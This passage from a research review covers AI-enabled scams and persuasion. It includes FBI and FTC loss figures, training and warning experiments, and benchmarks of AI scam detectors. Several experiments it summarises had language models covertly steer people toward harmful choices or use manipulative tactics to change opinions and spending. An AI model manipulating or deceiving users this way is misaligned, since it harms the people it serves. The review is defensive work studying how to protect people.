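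The participants also described how these methods fail. People who ignored unknown numbers missed important calls, including urgent medical ones. Ringing a relative doesn't help if they don't answer. A code word helps only someone who already suspects the call, and some participants could not believe that a cloned voice would fool them. The researchers recorded what people at one facility said they do, but did not test whether they do it under pressure. Del Mastro, for example, did not ring her daughter for five hours.

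A relative can notice what the target cannot, as Vivian did, but only after the target confides in them. R Street reports that nearly half of Americans are reluctant to admit that someone has conned them online. Some people have no one to ask, and a relative may be the one stealing from them.

### Practice and short warnings

Practice might strengthen habits that fail under pressure. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* with 144 people aged 50 and over in China. Everyone first read about common tricks, such as promising high returns with low risk or offering free services as bait. One group then chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which played a scammer on a screen that looked like the messaging app WeChat. Another group tried to talk a potential victim, also played by GPT-4o, out of falling for the scam. A third read a finished scam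 conversation, and a control group did nothing more. Everyone then had to identify the tricks used in new scam conversations, choosing from a list of six.

The people who had helped the victim did best, followed by those who had faced the scammer. Both groups beat the control group, and the helpers also beat the readers. This fits an earlier American field experiment that Deng and colleagues cite, in which people who advised others against fraudulent telemarketing became less susceptible themselves. When 84 participants took a similar test about a month later, the researchers no longer found a difference between the groups. The trained groups' scores had not dropped significantly, and the control group's had risen a little. With so few people left, the result doesn't show whether the benefit had gone.

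Every conversation in the test was a scam, so the experiment does not show whether training also makes people suspicious of honest callers. It may also underestimate the benefit of practising with a scammer. People in that group often broke off early, as they should with a real scammer, which gave them less to learn from. They saw all three planned tricks in only 35% of their conversations, compared with 90% for the helpers.

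A paragraph of text may be enough to help people resist political persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their views before and after talking with a language model instructed to change those views. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, xAI's Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions.

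Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that language models can sound confident, make honest mistakes, and follow instructions to persuade by presenting information selectively. In the second experiment, another group read the same text plus a specific warning about which side the model would argue for.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the housing experiment and a little over 3 points in the other. The specific and general warnings had similar effects (3.5 and 3.2 points), though a sample of that size could miss a modest difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

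The estimate that a warning halves persuasion is rough, because the model almost always argued against the participant's starting position, and people with extreme ratings tend to give milder ones the second time even if nobody persuades them. This makes it harder to say how much persuasion there was to prevent, though it doesn't undermine the comparison between warned and unwarned people. The experiments also measured views immediately after a conversation that had begun with the warning, so they don't show whether the protection lasts a week. A warning that halves the effect of a misleading argument may also halve the effect of a sound one. Orchinik and Rand say future work should test this on AI conversations that help people, such as those that debunk conspiracy theories.

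Someone still has to display the warning. A company with an honest chatbot could easily do so, but a campaign that wants to mislead voters won't put one on its own bot. A defensive agent, a browser or a social media platform could add it instead.

### Whether an assistant weakens its user's judgment

People who rely on habits also object that someone who always gets a verdict from an assistant may stop looking for the signs of a scam. That person would then be worse off than before whenever the assistant was absent or mistaken, for example on a landline, at the front door or during an unfamiliar scam. The story of Gwern's great-aunt fits this objection, but she may have lost her confidence before her daughter took over the calls.

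British refunds might also make people careless, but the data on them are weak evidence about whether assistants cause a loss of skill. The PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, and firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months. But firms told Frontier Economics that this ground for refusal is hard to use, even when they believe a customer was careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, and the rest could not have become less careful because of it. The owner of a defensive agent would know about the agent and hear from it regularly.

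The Chinese experiment is more useful for designing assistants. People learned more when they had to explain a scam to someone else than when they read about one. An assistant that asks "why might he want you to keep this from your family?" may therefore teach its user more than one that only announces "scam", because the user has to do some of the reasoning. Nobody in the experiment had an assistant, so this is an extrapolation. A direct test would give people an assistant for several months, take it away and then send them simulated scams.

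The objection is stronger for skills people use often. People judge emails every day, and they could get worse at it if software did it for them. Few people will ever hear a relative's cloned voice, so most people have little practice to lose. They need occasional rehearsal, and an assistant could help by reminding families to agree on a code word and testing them on it once a year.

### Money and legal responsibility

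These protections often support one another. An assistant can tell a frightened mother to ring her daughter, and a bank's hold on the transfer gives her time to do it. An assistant's records could also help with refunds. Australia plans to divide losses among the companies involved, but the lawyers Galvin and Kiley (2026) expect victims to ask their bank for the money without helping it identify the platform or phone company where the scam began. A log of the first messages would show which company that was.

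Assistants compete for money with cheaper protections. A code word costs nothing and a paragraph of warning almost nothing, so an assistant's value is what it adds to them, and a study that compares it with no protection will exaggerate its benefit. Refund rules give banks a reason to pay for assistants, but not expensive ones. Frontier Economics puts consumers' domestic losses to APP fraud over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, at £350 million a year, or about £6.50 for each of some 54 million adults. A bank might therefore pay for a simple monitor on its customers' phones, but not for Gwern's guardian angel at $1,000 a month, except perhaps for a few very rich customers.

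Personal assistants could shift legal responsibility for fraud losses onto customers. The UK already expects customers to heed relevant warnings. If a private assistant's alert counted as such a warning, a bank could refuse to refund a customer who had dismissed it, and people with assistants could end up with less legal protection than people without them. Regulators might also come to expect everyone to have an assistant as a normal precaution. Losses would then fall again on the people least likely to have one, whom refunds now protect even if they have never heard of the refund policy.

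AI agents that make payments raise a further problem, because these rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. British refunds cover payments that a deceived customer authorised, while Singapore's framework covers payments the customer did not authorise. If a customer gives her agent general permission to pay bills and a forged invoice fools it, it isn't clear which kind of payment this is. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans rules on agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Until the FCA settles the question, her bank could argue that she authorised the payment and that the criminal deceived only her agent.

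## How much harm AI-enabled fraud and persuasion do, and whether people can resist unaided

The value of defences against AI-enabled fraud depends partly on how much AI adds to ordinary fraud, which nobody has measured directly. The closest thing to an official count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (about 2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

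### What victims report

The average loss was about $39,900 for complaints that mentioned AI and $20,699 for all complaints. Most of the gap comes from the type of fraud. Investment scams, in which criminals sell fake shares or cryptocurrency, cost each victim far more than other scams, and they make up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22%. For all other complaints, the averages were about $14,500 and $13,100, a difference of 11%. AI may not have caused even these smaller differences, because people who lose more probably write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

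| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance scams and fake relatives | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
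| Posing as a government official | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in the AI complaints. Distress calls like the one Del Mastro received cost victims a little over $5 million, or less than 0.03% of all reported losses. These calls get much of the press coverage because they are so cruel, but an assistant that stopped them all would barely reduce the national total.

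The AI count may be too low. The FBI includes a complaint if it mentions AI, and a victim who unknowingly chatted with a language model for weeks has no reason to mention it. The FBI sees the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't recognise AI's role. That is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because these scams also work without AI. The same document describes criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour to run them.

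The count may also be too high, since a mention of AI doesn't prove that AI caused the loss. Someone who paid for a share in an imaginary "AI trading bot" could be counted even if the scammers used no AI. A victim may also blame a voice clone for a call that a skilled mimic could have made over a bad phone line. The FBI first published such figures for 2025 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), so there is no earlier year to compare. Total reported losses rose 26% in 2025, but the data don't show how much of that rise came from AI.

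Older people lose the most. Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with losses of $7.7 billion, an average of $38,500, while people in their thirties filed 153,293 with losses of $1.7 billion. Only 1.6% of the older group's complaints mentioned AI, compared with 2.4% of the rest, perhaps because criminals use AI less on older people or because older people are less likely to notice it. But those complaints accounted for 39% of the money lost in all complaints that mentioned AI, at about $112,000 each. In the FTC's 2024 data, the median loss was $1,000 for people in their seventies and about $417 for people in their twenties. AARP, an American organisation for older people, attributes this partly to older people having more to lose, so larger losses alone are not evidence of poor judgment.

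Consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023, according to the FTC. The number of reports was stable, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Reported losses reached $15.9 billion in 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official who attributes the increase partly to a sharp rise in reported losses of $100,000 or more. About half the money went to investment scams, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, and scams that began on social media took more than those that began anywhere else.

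More convincing scams would produce this pattern of steady reports and rising losses, but so would a shift by criminals from small purchase scams to long cryptocurrency investment scams, which needs no AI. Britain's mixed figures don't show which explanation is right, because neither the regulator's evaluation nor the banks' count separates out scams that used AI. The fall in scams covered by the refund rules suggests that bank rules can outweigh whatever AI was adding to that kind of fraud at the time.

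All these totals also leave out people who never report. Older Americans reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2024, four times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2025). The FTC estimates that the true figure could be as high as $81.5 billion, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. That upper estimate is 34 times the reported sum, which mostly shows how little anyone knows about unreported fraud. The 4% share for AI is therefore a share of reported fraud, which is a small and unrepresentative part of all fraud.

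### Why phishing experiments stop short of the click

Fraud complaints can't show whether a victim would have resisted a clumsier version of the same scam. An experiment could test this by sending some people phishing emails written by AI and others phishing emails written by criminals, then comparing how many in each group fell for them. But the most realistic experiment would target people who had not agreed to take part.

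*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which studies attacks built from a person's public social media posts, ruled out direct tests on targeted people for this reason. Instead, one group saw three AI-written emails and another saw three real phishing emails from a database that anti-phishing organisations share. Both groups also saw two honest emails, and nobody knew that the study was about AI. Participants rated how suspicious and how well made each message seemed. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a test closer to a real attack on an office. The researchers asked working people about their jobs and workplaces, had a language model write emails that used varying amounts of this information, and asked the recipients whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

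Designs like these can rank messages against one another, but they can't measure how many people would have typed in a password, because volunteers rating emails pay closer attention than an accountant clearing an inbox at five o'clock. Listening tests with cloned voices have the same limit, because a volunteer asked whether a recording is real is in a much better position to judge than a mother who hears what sounds like her daughter screaming.

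### How far a chatbot can move opinions

Persuasion is easier to study, because changing a volunteer's opinion of housing policy does little harm. In the first version of an early and much-cited study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people held short debates with a human or with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and some of their opponents received personal information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, people who debated it had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. The later version by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025) had 900 participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives that version's results as an 81.2% increase in the odds and a 64.4% success rate, which are equivalent because raising even odds by 81% gives a 64% chance.

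In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with one of 19 language models that tried to change their view, and rate it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

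Of eight strategies tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, giving many facts and pieces of evidence was the most persuasive. It also reduced accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasive effect, since explicitly telling one model to make things up raised its share of false claims without making it more persuasive.

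In the same experiments, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A criminal group or a campaign with a modest budget could do the same, and no AI company would be able to stop it.

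In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested leading AI models against human persuaders. Compared with a neutral chat, randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 13.9. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen their topics, had three weeks' notice and paid research time, and were competing for a £1,000 prize. The researchers then let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

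The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to a human's pace and message length. It normally answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it did exactly as well as the debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion.

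AI's advantage over a good human con artist may be smaller in phone scams, because people can take in only so many spoken words a minute, so a cloned voice can't present as many facts as a chatbot can. This is a guess, since the experiments used only text. But even at human speed, the AI argued as well as trained champions, and a criminal can run thousands of copies without paying or coercing anyone to do the talking.

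### From opinions to money

Changing a rating on a scale is very different from making a bank transfer. Experiments in which people make decisions come closer, though the stakes vary.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 participants imaginary dilemmas about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same with a list of established psychological tactics. In the purchase dilemmas, people moved towards a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the secretly biased adviser, compared with 28% with the helpful one. (The paper's own summary gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional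 dilemmas, the figures were 42% and 13%. The adviser with the list of tactics was no more effective than the biased adviser without it.

Those choices cost the participants nothing. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and let them act on their views with small sums. Participants could give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign, invest about $1 in a fund they had chosen, or trade their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers invented the campaigns, funds and supplements, but the participants did not know that. The table compares people who read one-sided cards with people who talked to a Gemini instructed to use manipulative tactics. The middle columns cover only those who started on the opposite side.

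| Topic | Changed sides after cards | Changed sides after AI | Put money in after cards | Put money in after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed opinions on all three topics but clearly affected spending only in finance. The small differences in campaign donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance. A study that measures only opinions would therefore probably overstate AI's effect on spending, by an amount that depends on the subject. The AI-related losses recorded by the FBI are also concentrated in finance, where the AI had its strongest effect, but staking a dollar in a game that participants believed could double it is a poor proxy for risking a pension.

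A second version of Gemini had the same covert goal but was instructed not to deceive. It used manipulative tactics in 9% of its policy replies, compared with 30% for the first version, and was usually about as effective. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less persuasion. Software that looks only for pressure would therefore have little to flag in many of these conversations.

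The clearest evidence that AI can persuade people to part with real money comes from 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Fundraisers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade strangers to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI 21.3 pence more. The charity was real and the AI was supposed to use real facts, so the result is better evidence about honest fundraising than about fraud. These donors didn't need a warning to protect them, but a thief could use the same skill.

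The effects of AI persuasion fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead in donations had also disappeared when the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later. This is somewhat reassuring for elections, because a campaign would have to keep people talking until polling day, but not for fraud, where the thief only needs the victim to believe him until the transfer goes through.

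The effects may also be weaker outside the laboratory. The participants had agreed to take part for pay and stayed for a median of 14 minutes in the opinion experiments, whereas most people delete a stranger's message. Getting people to open and answer a message may be the hard part, and better arguments do little to help with that.

### Whether personal details help

Much of the fear of AI persuasion is that a machine that knows your age, worries and politics could choose the argument that works on you. The evidence is mixed. In the GPT-4 debates, the model was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the people it debated. Without that information, its odds of persuading them were 21% higher than human opponents' odds, a difference that could have been chance. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages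 tailored to the reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones.

By contrast, the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tried three methods, which ranged from giving the model a person's views and reasons to training it on people's age, gender and party. None added more than one point. Other results fall in between. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites work by Argyle and colleagues in which tailored messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written general one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse in both. A scammer with out-of-date information about a target may therefore do better with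 a generic message.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare. The 81% figure compares a personalised AI with humans, so it mixes the effect of personal information with the effect of using an AI. The 0.43-point figure compares the same model with and without that information, which is the right comparison for this question, and it comes from a far larger sample. Even the unpersonalised chatbot in those experiments could read people's replies and answer their objections, so it may already have captured most of the benefit of a profile.

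*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they felt, but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity. People's opinion of a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to its influence on them, including when a company reports that users find its assistant trustworthy.

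The political experiments tested personal details as a source of better arguments, not as forged proof of identity, so they don't show that such details are useless to a fraudster. In a debate on tax, knowing that the listener is a 45-year-old nurse helps a little in choosing an argument, whereas a scammer needs her manager's name and the supplier she pays on Fridays to make the message believable at all. The voice that Del Mastro heard was personalised in this way, and no general-purpose voice could have replaced it. *Engineered Persuasion* comes closer to testing how fraud uses personal details, though it measures what office workers say they would do, not what they actually do.

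### Resisting without help

In the 2026 experiments, people could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect). People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones. This is not very surprising, since few people can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and the participants were presumably not trying to.

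Between 76% and 87% of the people advised by Sabour's manipulative chatbots found them helpful. In the purchase dilemmas, 13% said without prompting that they had noticed signs of a hidden motive, and 29% did when the adviser used psychological tactics. In the emotional dilemmas, 8% to 10% did, not far above the 2.5% who suspected the honest adviser. More people may have noticed than said so, since nobody asked them, but noticing was not enough to stop the harm in most cases.

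People do have some ability to resist AI persuasion, though. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). The one-paragraph warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found no such effect from simply labelling a message as AI-written, which suggests that people need to be told how the persuasion works, not only that AI is doing it. Both results concern political opinions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still know little about whether AI can make people believe false things as easily as true ones, and ethical limits make realistic tests hard.

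The stronger evidence that unaided judgment fails comes from ordinary fraud. About 96% of the losses reported to the FBI came from victims who did not mention AI. Many of them may have failed to notice it, but people were losing billions to online scams long before chatbots could hold a conversation. A defence against fraud would be worth having even without AI. This weakens the most dramatic case for personal assistants, that AI has suddenly overwhelmed human judgment, but the need for protection is about the same.

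AI seems most likely to add to the damage in long written conversations about money, where a criminal can use it to produce plausible facts faster than anyone can check them. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations, each slightly different. The available figures don't show how many such conversations end in a loss. An assistant built for this threat would need to follow a friendly exchange for weeks and question it before the first deposit, which is harder than recognising a screaming voice and a demand for a wire transfer.

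## How well AI detects scam messages and calls

In recent tests, the better AI detectors caught more than 90% of scams, including romance scams that ran for hundreds of messages. False alarms are the larger problem, because most people receive far more honest calls than fraudulent ones. Researchers know less about whether correct warnings stop people from paying, because their experiments measured suspicion and stated intentions, with no money at stake.

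### From the call to the warning

A detector for live calls has to select which calls to monitor, transcribe the speech, check the words for signs of a scam, keep track of what was said earlier and determine when to interrupt. Google's Scam Detection does most of this on the phone.

The feature never runs on calls with the user's contacts, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. This protects private conversations and avoids many false alarms, but it may miss a criminal who fakes a relative's number. Del Mastro's caller used an unknown number, so her phone could have monitored the call if it had supported the feature and she had turned it on. Google's similar feature for text messages also excludes contacts but is on by default.

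*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that transcribes a call in short segments and passes each one to a language model. Newer Pixel phones use Gemini Nano, which is small enough to run on the device, to check calls for scams. Older Pixels use smaller machine-learning models, which did worse in Google's own testing. Google's example of a scam is a caller who asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, which no real courier does.

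Looking up a scammer's links in a database of known threats is a much weaker method. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, checked 31,288 links from scam messages that people had posted on Reddit against VirusTotal, which combines more than 70 antivirus engines. No engine had ever analysed 71% of the links, and none had flagged 64% of the rest, so the databases would have caught only about one link in ten. A language model can judge the message around the link even if the link is new.

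A scam that takes weeks also requires memory, because a request for money may look suspicious only beside something the person wrote a month earlier. Rereading the whole chat every few messages is expensive. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector for text chats that keeps a running summary instead. It works as follows:

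1. Each time the other person writes, a language model looks for links, phone numbers and email addresses. If the sender claims to represent a company, the system searches the web for that company's real contact details and compares them.
2. After the first three messages, the system summarises who the sender claims to be, who they seem to be and how threatening the conversation looks. It updates the summary every five messages if it finds no threat and every two if the threat is high.
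3. Using the summary and the latest messages, the system judges whether the chat is heading towards a scam.
4. If so, it writes the user a short piece of advice in plain language.

The researchers tested the memory on 83 real conversations with romance scammers, half of them longer than 469 messages. A detector that judged only the last six messages caught 48% of them. One that read the whole transcript caught 98%, and the system with the summary caught all 83. That system processed about 23 times less text than a detector that reread the chat every three messages. However, it needed DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, which is far too large for a phone. With a model about a ninth of that size, the system still caught 99% of the scams, but the first alarm came after 15 messages on average instead of nine.

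The designer also has to set a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the phone interrupts. Google describes its threshold only as a high likelihood of a scam.

Android has another protection that doesn't depend on what the caller says, so a scammer can't avoid it by changing his wording. If someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen on a call with a number that isn't in their contacts, the phone shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before they can continue. A son helping his father pay a bill by phone wouldn't normally trigger it, because his father would usually have his number saved. If an honest helper's number isn't saved, the user is delayed by only 30 seconds.

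### How many warnings would be right

If one call in 1,000 is a scam, as in the earlier invented example, a detector that catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones in every 100,000 calls, so about 9% of its warnings would be right.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of scams caught and *f* the false positive rate, the share of warnings that are right is

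*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When scams are rare, the share of warnings that are correct depends much more on the false positive rate than on the share of scams caught. Catching every scam would raise the share of correct warnings only from 8.7% to 9.1%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

Monitoring fewer calls can help just as much. If one call in ten comes from a stranger, and all the scams are among those calls, ignoring contacts raises the base rate to one in 100. About 49% of the detector's warnings would then be right, even with the original false positive rate of 1%. Along with privacy, this is a good reason for Google to exempt contacts.

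The base rate also varies widely between people. According to Google, more than half of Americans reported receiving at least one scam call a day in 2024. For someone who gets ten calls a day, one of them a scam, 91% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. That figure is probably too high, because many scam calls are recordings that people hang up on before a detector has anything to judge.

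At the original base rate of one scam in 1,000 calls, someone who gets five calls a day would see a false alarm about every three weeks and a correct one about every seven months. By the time the real scam came, they might well be dismissing the alerts without reading them. But even if only 9% of warnings are right, a flagged call is almost 90 times as likely to be a scam as an average one. That justifies hanging up and ringing back on a known number, which takes two minutes, but not letting software end the call or block a payment on its own.

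### Why the benchmarks disagree

Published scores for AI scam detectors range from about 64% to 99%. Much of the difference comes from the test material, especially the legitimate messages that researchers mix in with the scams.

The high scores come from tests on phone calls in police files. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of real phone scams from the Korean National Police and a similar number of honest conversations, including financial consultations, everyday talk and simulated calls from officials. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 97% of the conversations correctly and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 87%. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 38 of the 1,426 honest conversations (2.7%), while Gemini flagged 351 (25%), which accounts for nearly all of its errors. The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models by training them further on examples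 of the task. Two of these, each with about 11 billion parameters, got 99% right and flagged only four honest conversations. A model with one billion parameters, included because it could run on a police officer's phone, got just 63% right.

The low score comes from Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*. They collected 2,742 items, mostly Reddit posts asking whether something was a scam, screenshots from Google Images and messages that paid volunteers submitted. They labelled each item scam, clean or uncertain, using "uncertain" when even an expert could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address. They tested nine models, all now old. With a plain instruction, the best of them (listed as ChatGPT 4o1) chose the right label 64% of the time. It caught 92% of the scams, but correctly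 labelled only 58% of the clean items and 23% of the uncertain ones.

Uncertain items made up 29% of that test, while the Korean test had none. Without them, the same model was right 81% of the time. Its failure on uncertain items still matters, because it usually gave a definite verdict where an expert would not. An assistant that says "I can't tell from this message, so ring the number on your bank card" would be more useful than one that guesses.

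Lu and Butler ran the largest of these tests. They used software to extract the text from screenshots of 175,430 scam exchanges, posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025, and used a one-sentence prompt to ask four models whether each was a scam. For comparison, they used a public collection of more than 230,000 honest conversations between people about ordinary topics. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams and refused to read the message in about 4% of cases. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the honest conversations. Mistral Fraud, which its developer fine-tuned to detect fraud, flagged 60.2% of the honest conversations, too many for practical use.

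All four models had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams. These begin with a casual text apparently meant for someone else, turn into a friendly chat and, often weeks later, end with an investment offer. The small talk varies with every reply and at first contains nothing fraudulent. Fake parcel and toll notices were among the easiest to detect, since thousands of them share nearly the same wording and include a link. In the Reddit data, scams that depend on a reply grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for those that depend on a link. Some of that growth may come from more people reporting scams, but the shift means that a detector that performs well on parcel notices will look better on an old dataset than on a new one.

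Adnan and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much better detector. In a set of 278 conversations they assembled themselves, it caught 126 of 128 scams and flagged four of 150 honest chats (2.7%). One missed scam was a wrong-number chat that ended before the stranger asked for anything, and the other never reached a request for money. All four false alarms were unusually long, honest wrong-number chats.

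The researchers then wrote 76 honest conversations that open the way a scam would, such as a recruiter's first message or a relative asking for help. Their system flagged five of these (6.6%), including two of the ten wrong-number chats. The system probably can't do much better with so little evidence, because in the first week a lonely person who texts a stranger by mistake and keeps chatting looks the same as a scammer.

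This also casts doubt on the perfect score against romance scammers. All 83 conversations were scams, so a detector that flagged every chat would also have scored 100%. The system typically raised its alarm by the sixth message, when a scammer has usually done little except be friendly. The test doesn't show how often it would flag an honest person on a dating app.

The false positive rates in these tests depend as much on the honest conversations used as on the model. The clearest example is GPT-4o, which Kim and colleagues also tested for SCRIPTMIND. The scams in that test were calls from fake prosecutors, and the honest conversations were all calls in which a real police officer summons someone to the station. Half of the conversations were honest, and false alarms made up 10% of all GPT-4o's verdicts, so it flagged about one honest call in five.

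| Honest conversations in the test | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chats between people about ordinary topics | Llama 3.3 | 0.5% |
| Chats between people about ordinary topics | Mistral Fraud | 60.2% |
| Korean financial consultations, everyday talk and simulated official calls | Two fine-tuned models | 0.3% |
| Korean financial consultations, everyday talk and simulated official calls | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
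| Korean financial consultations, everyday talk and simulated official calls | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% |
| Korean calls from genuine police officers | GPT-4o | about 20% |
| English dialogues, a tenth of them similar to scams | DeepSeek-V3.1 with a summary | 2.7% |
| English chats that open like a scam | DeepSeek-V3.1 with a summary | 6.6% |

Fine-tuning produced both the best and the worst results in the table. A fine-tuned model can learn patterns specific to one dataset, such as the way a particular gang's callers introduce themselves, and then do badly on others. When Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, it scored 59% on items from their own collection but only 39% on nearly 60,000 items from a security company. Llama 3.1, which was not fine-tuned, scored about 60% on both. The Korean models' 0.3% may therefore hold only for Korean calls like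 those they were trained on.

Information from outside the conversation reduces false alarms more reliably. When Adnan and colleagues switched off the step that compares a sender's contact details with the company's real ones, their system flagged ten honest chats instead of four and caught the same number of scams.

On a phone where one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, about half of a detector's warnings would be right if its false positive rate were 0.1%. None of these tests can show that a detector reaches that rate. With 150 honest conversations, the true rate behind a measured 2.7% could be from 1% to 6.7%. Being reasonably sure of a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest conversations without a false alarm. Lu and Butler had enough honest chats, but these looked nothing like scams. If the measured rates held on such a phone, about 16% of Llama 3.3's warnings would be right, and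 less than 4% of those from the system by Adnan and colleagues.

The large models in these tests are well behind the best ones now available, so the scores probably understate what a large model can do. Better models should mistake fewer genuine police officers for scammers. They will help less with a friendly stranger when there is no evidence of a scam yet. A phone also still has to run a small model or send private conversations elsewhere.

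### What people do after a warning

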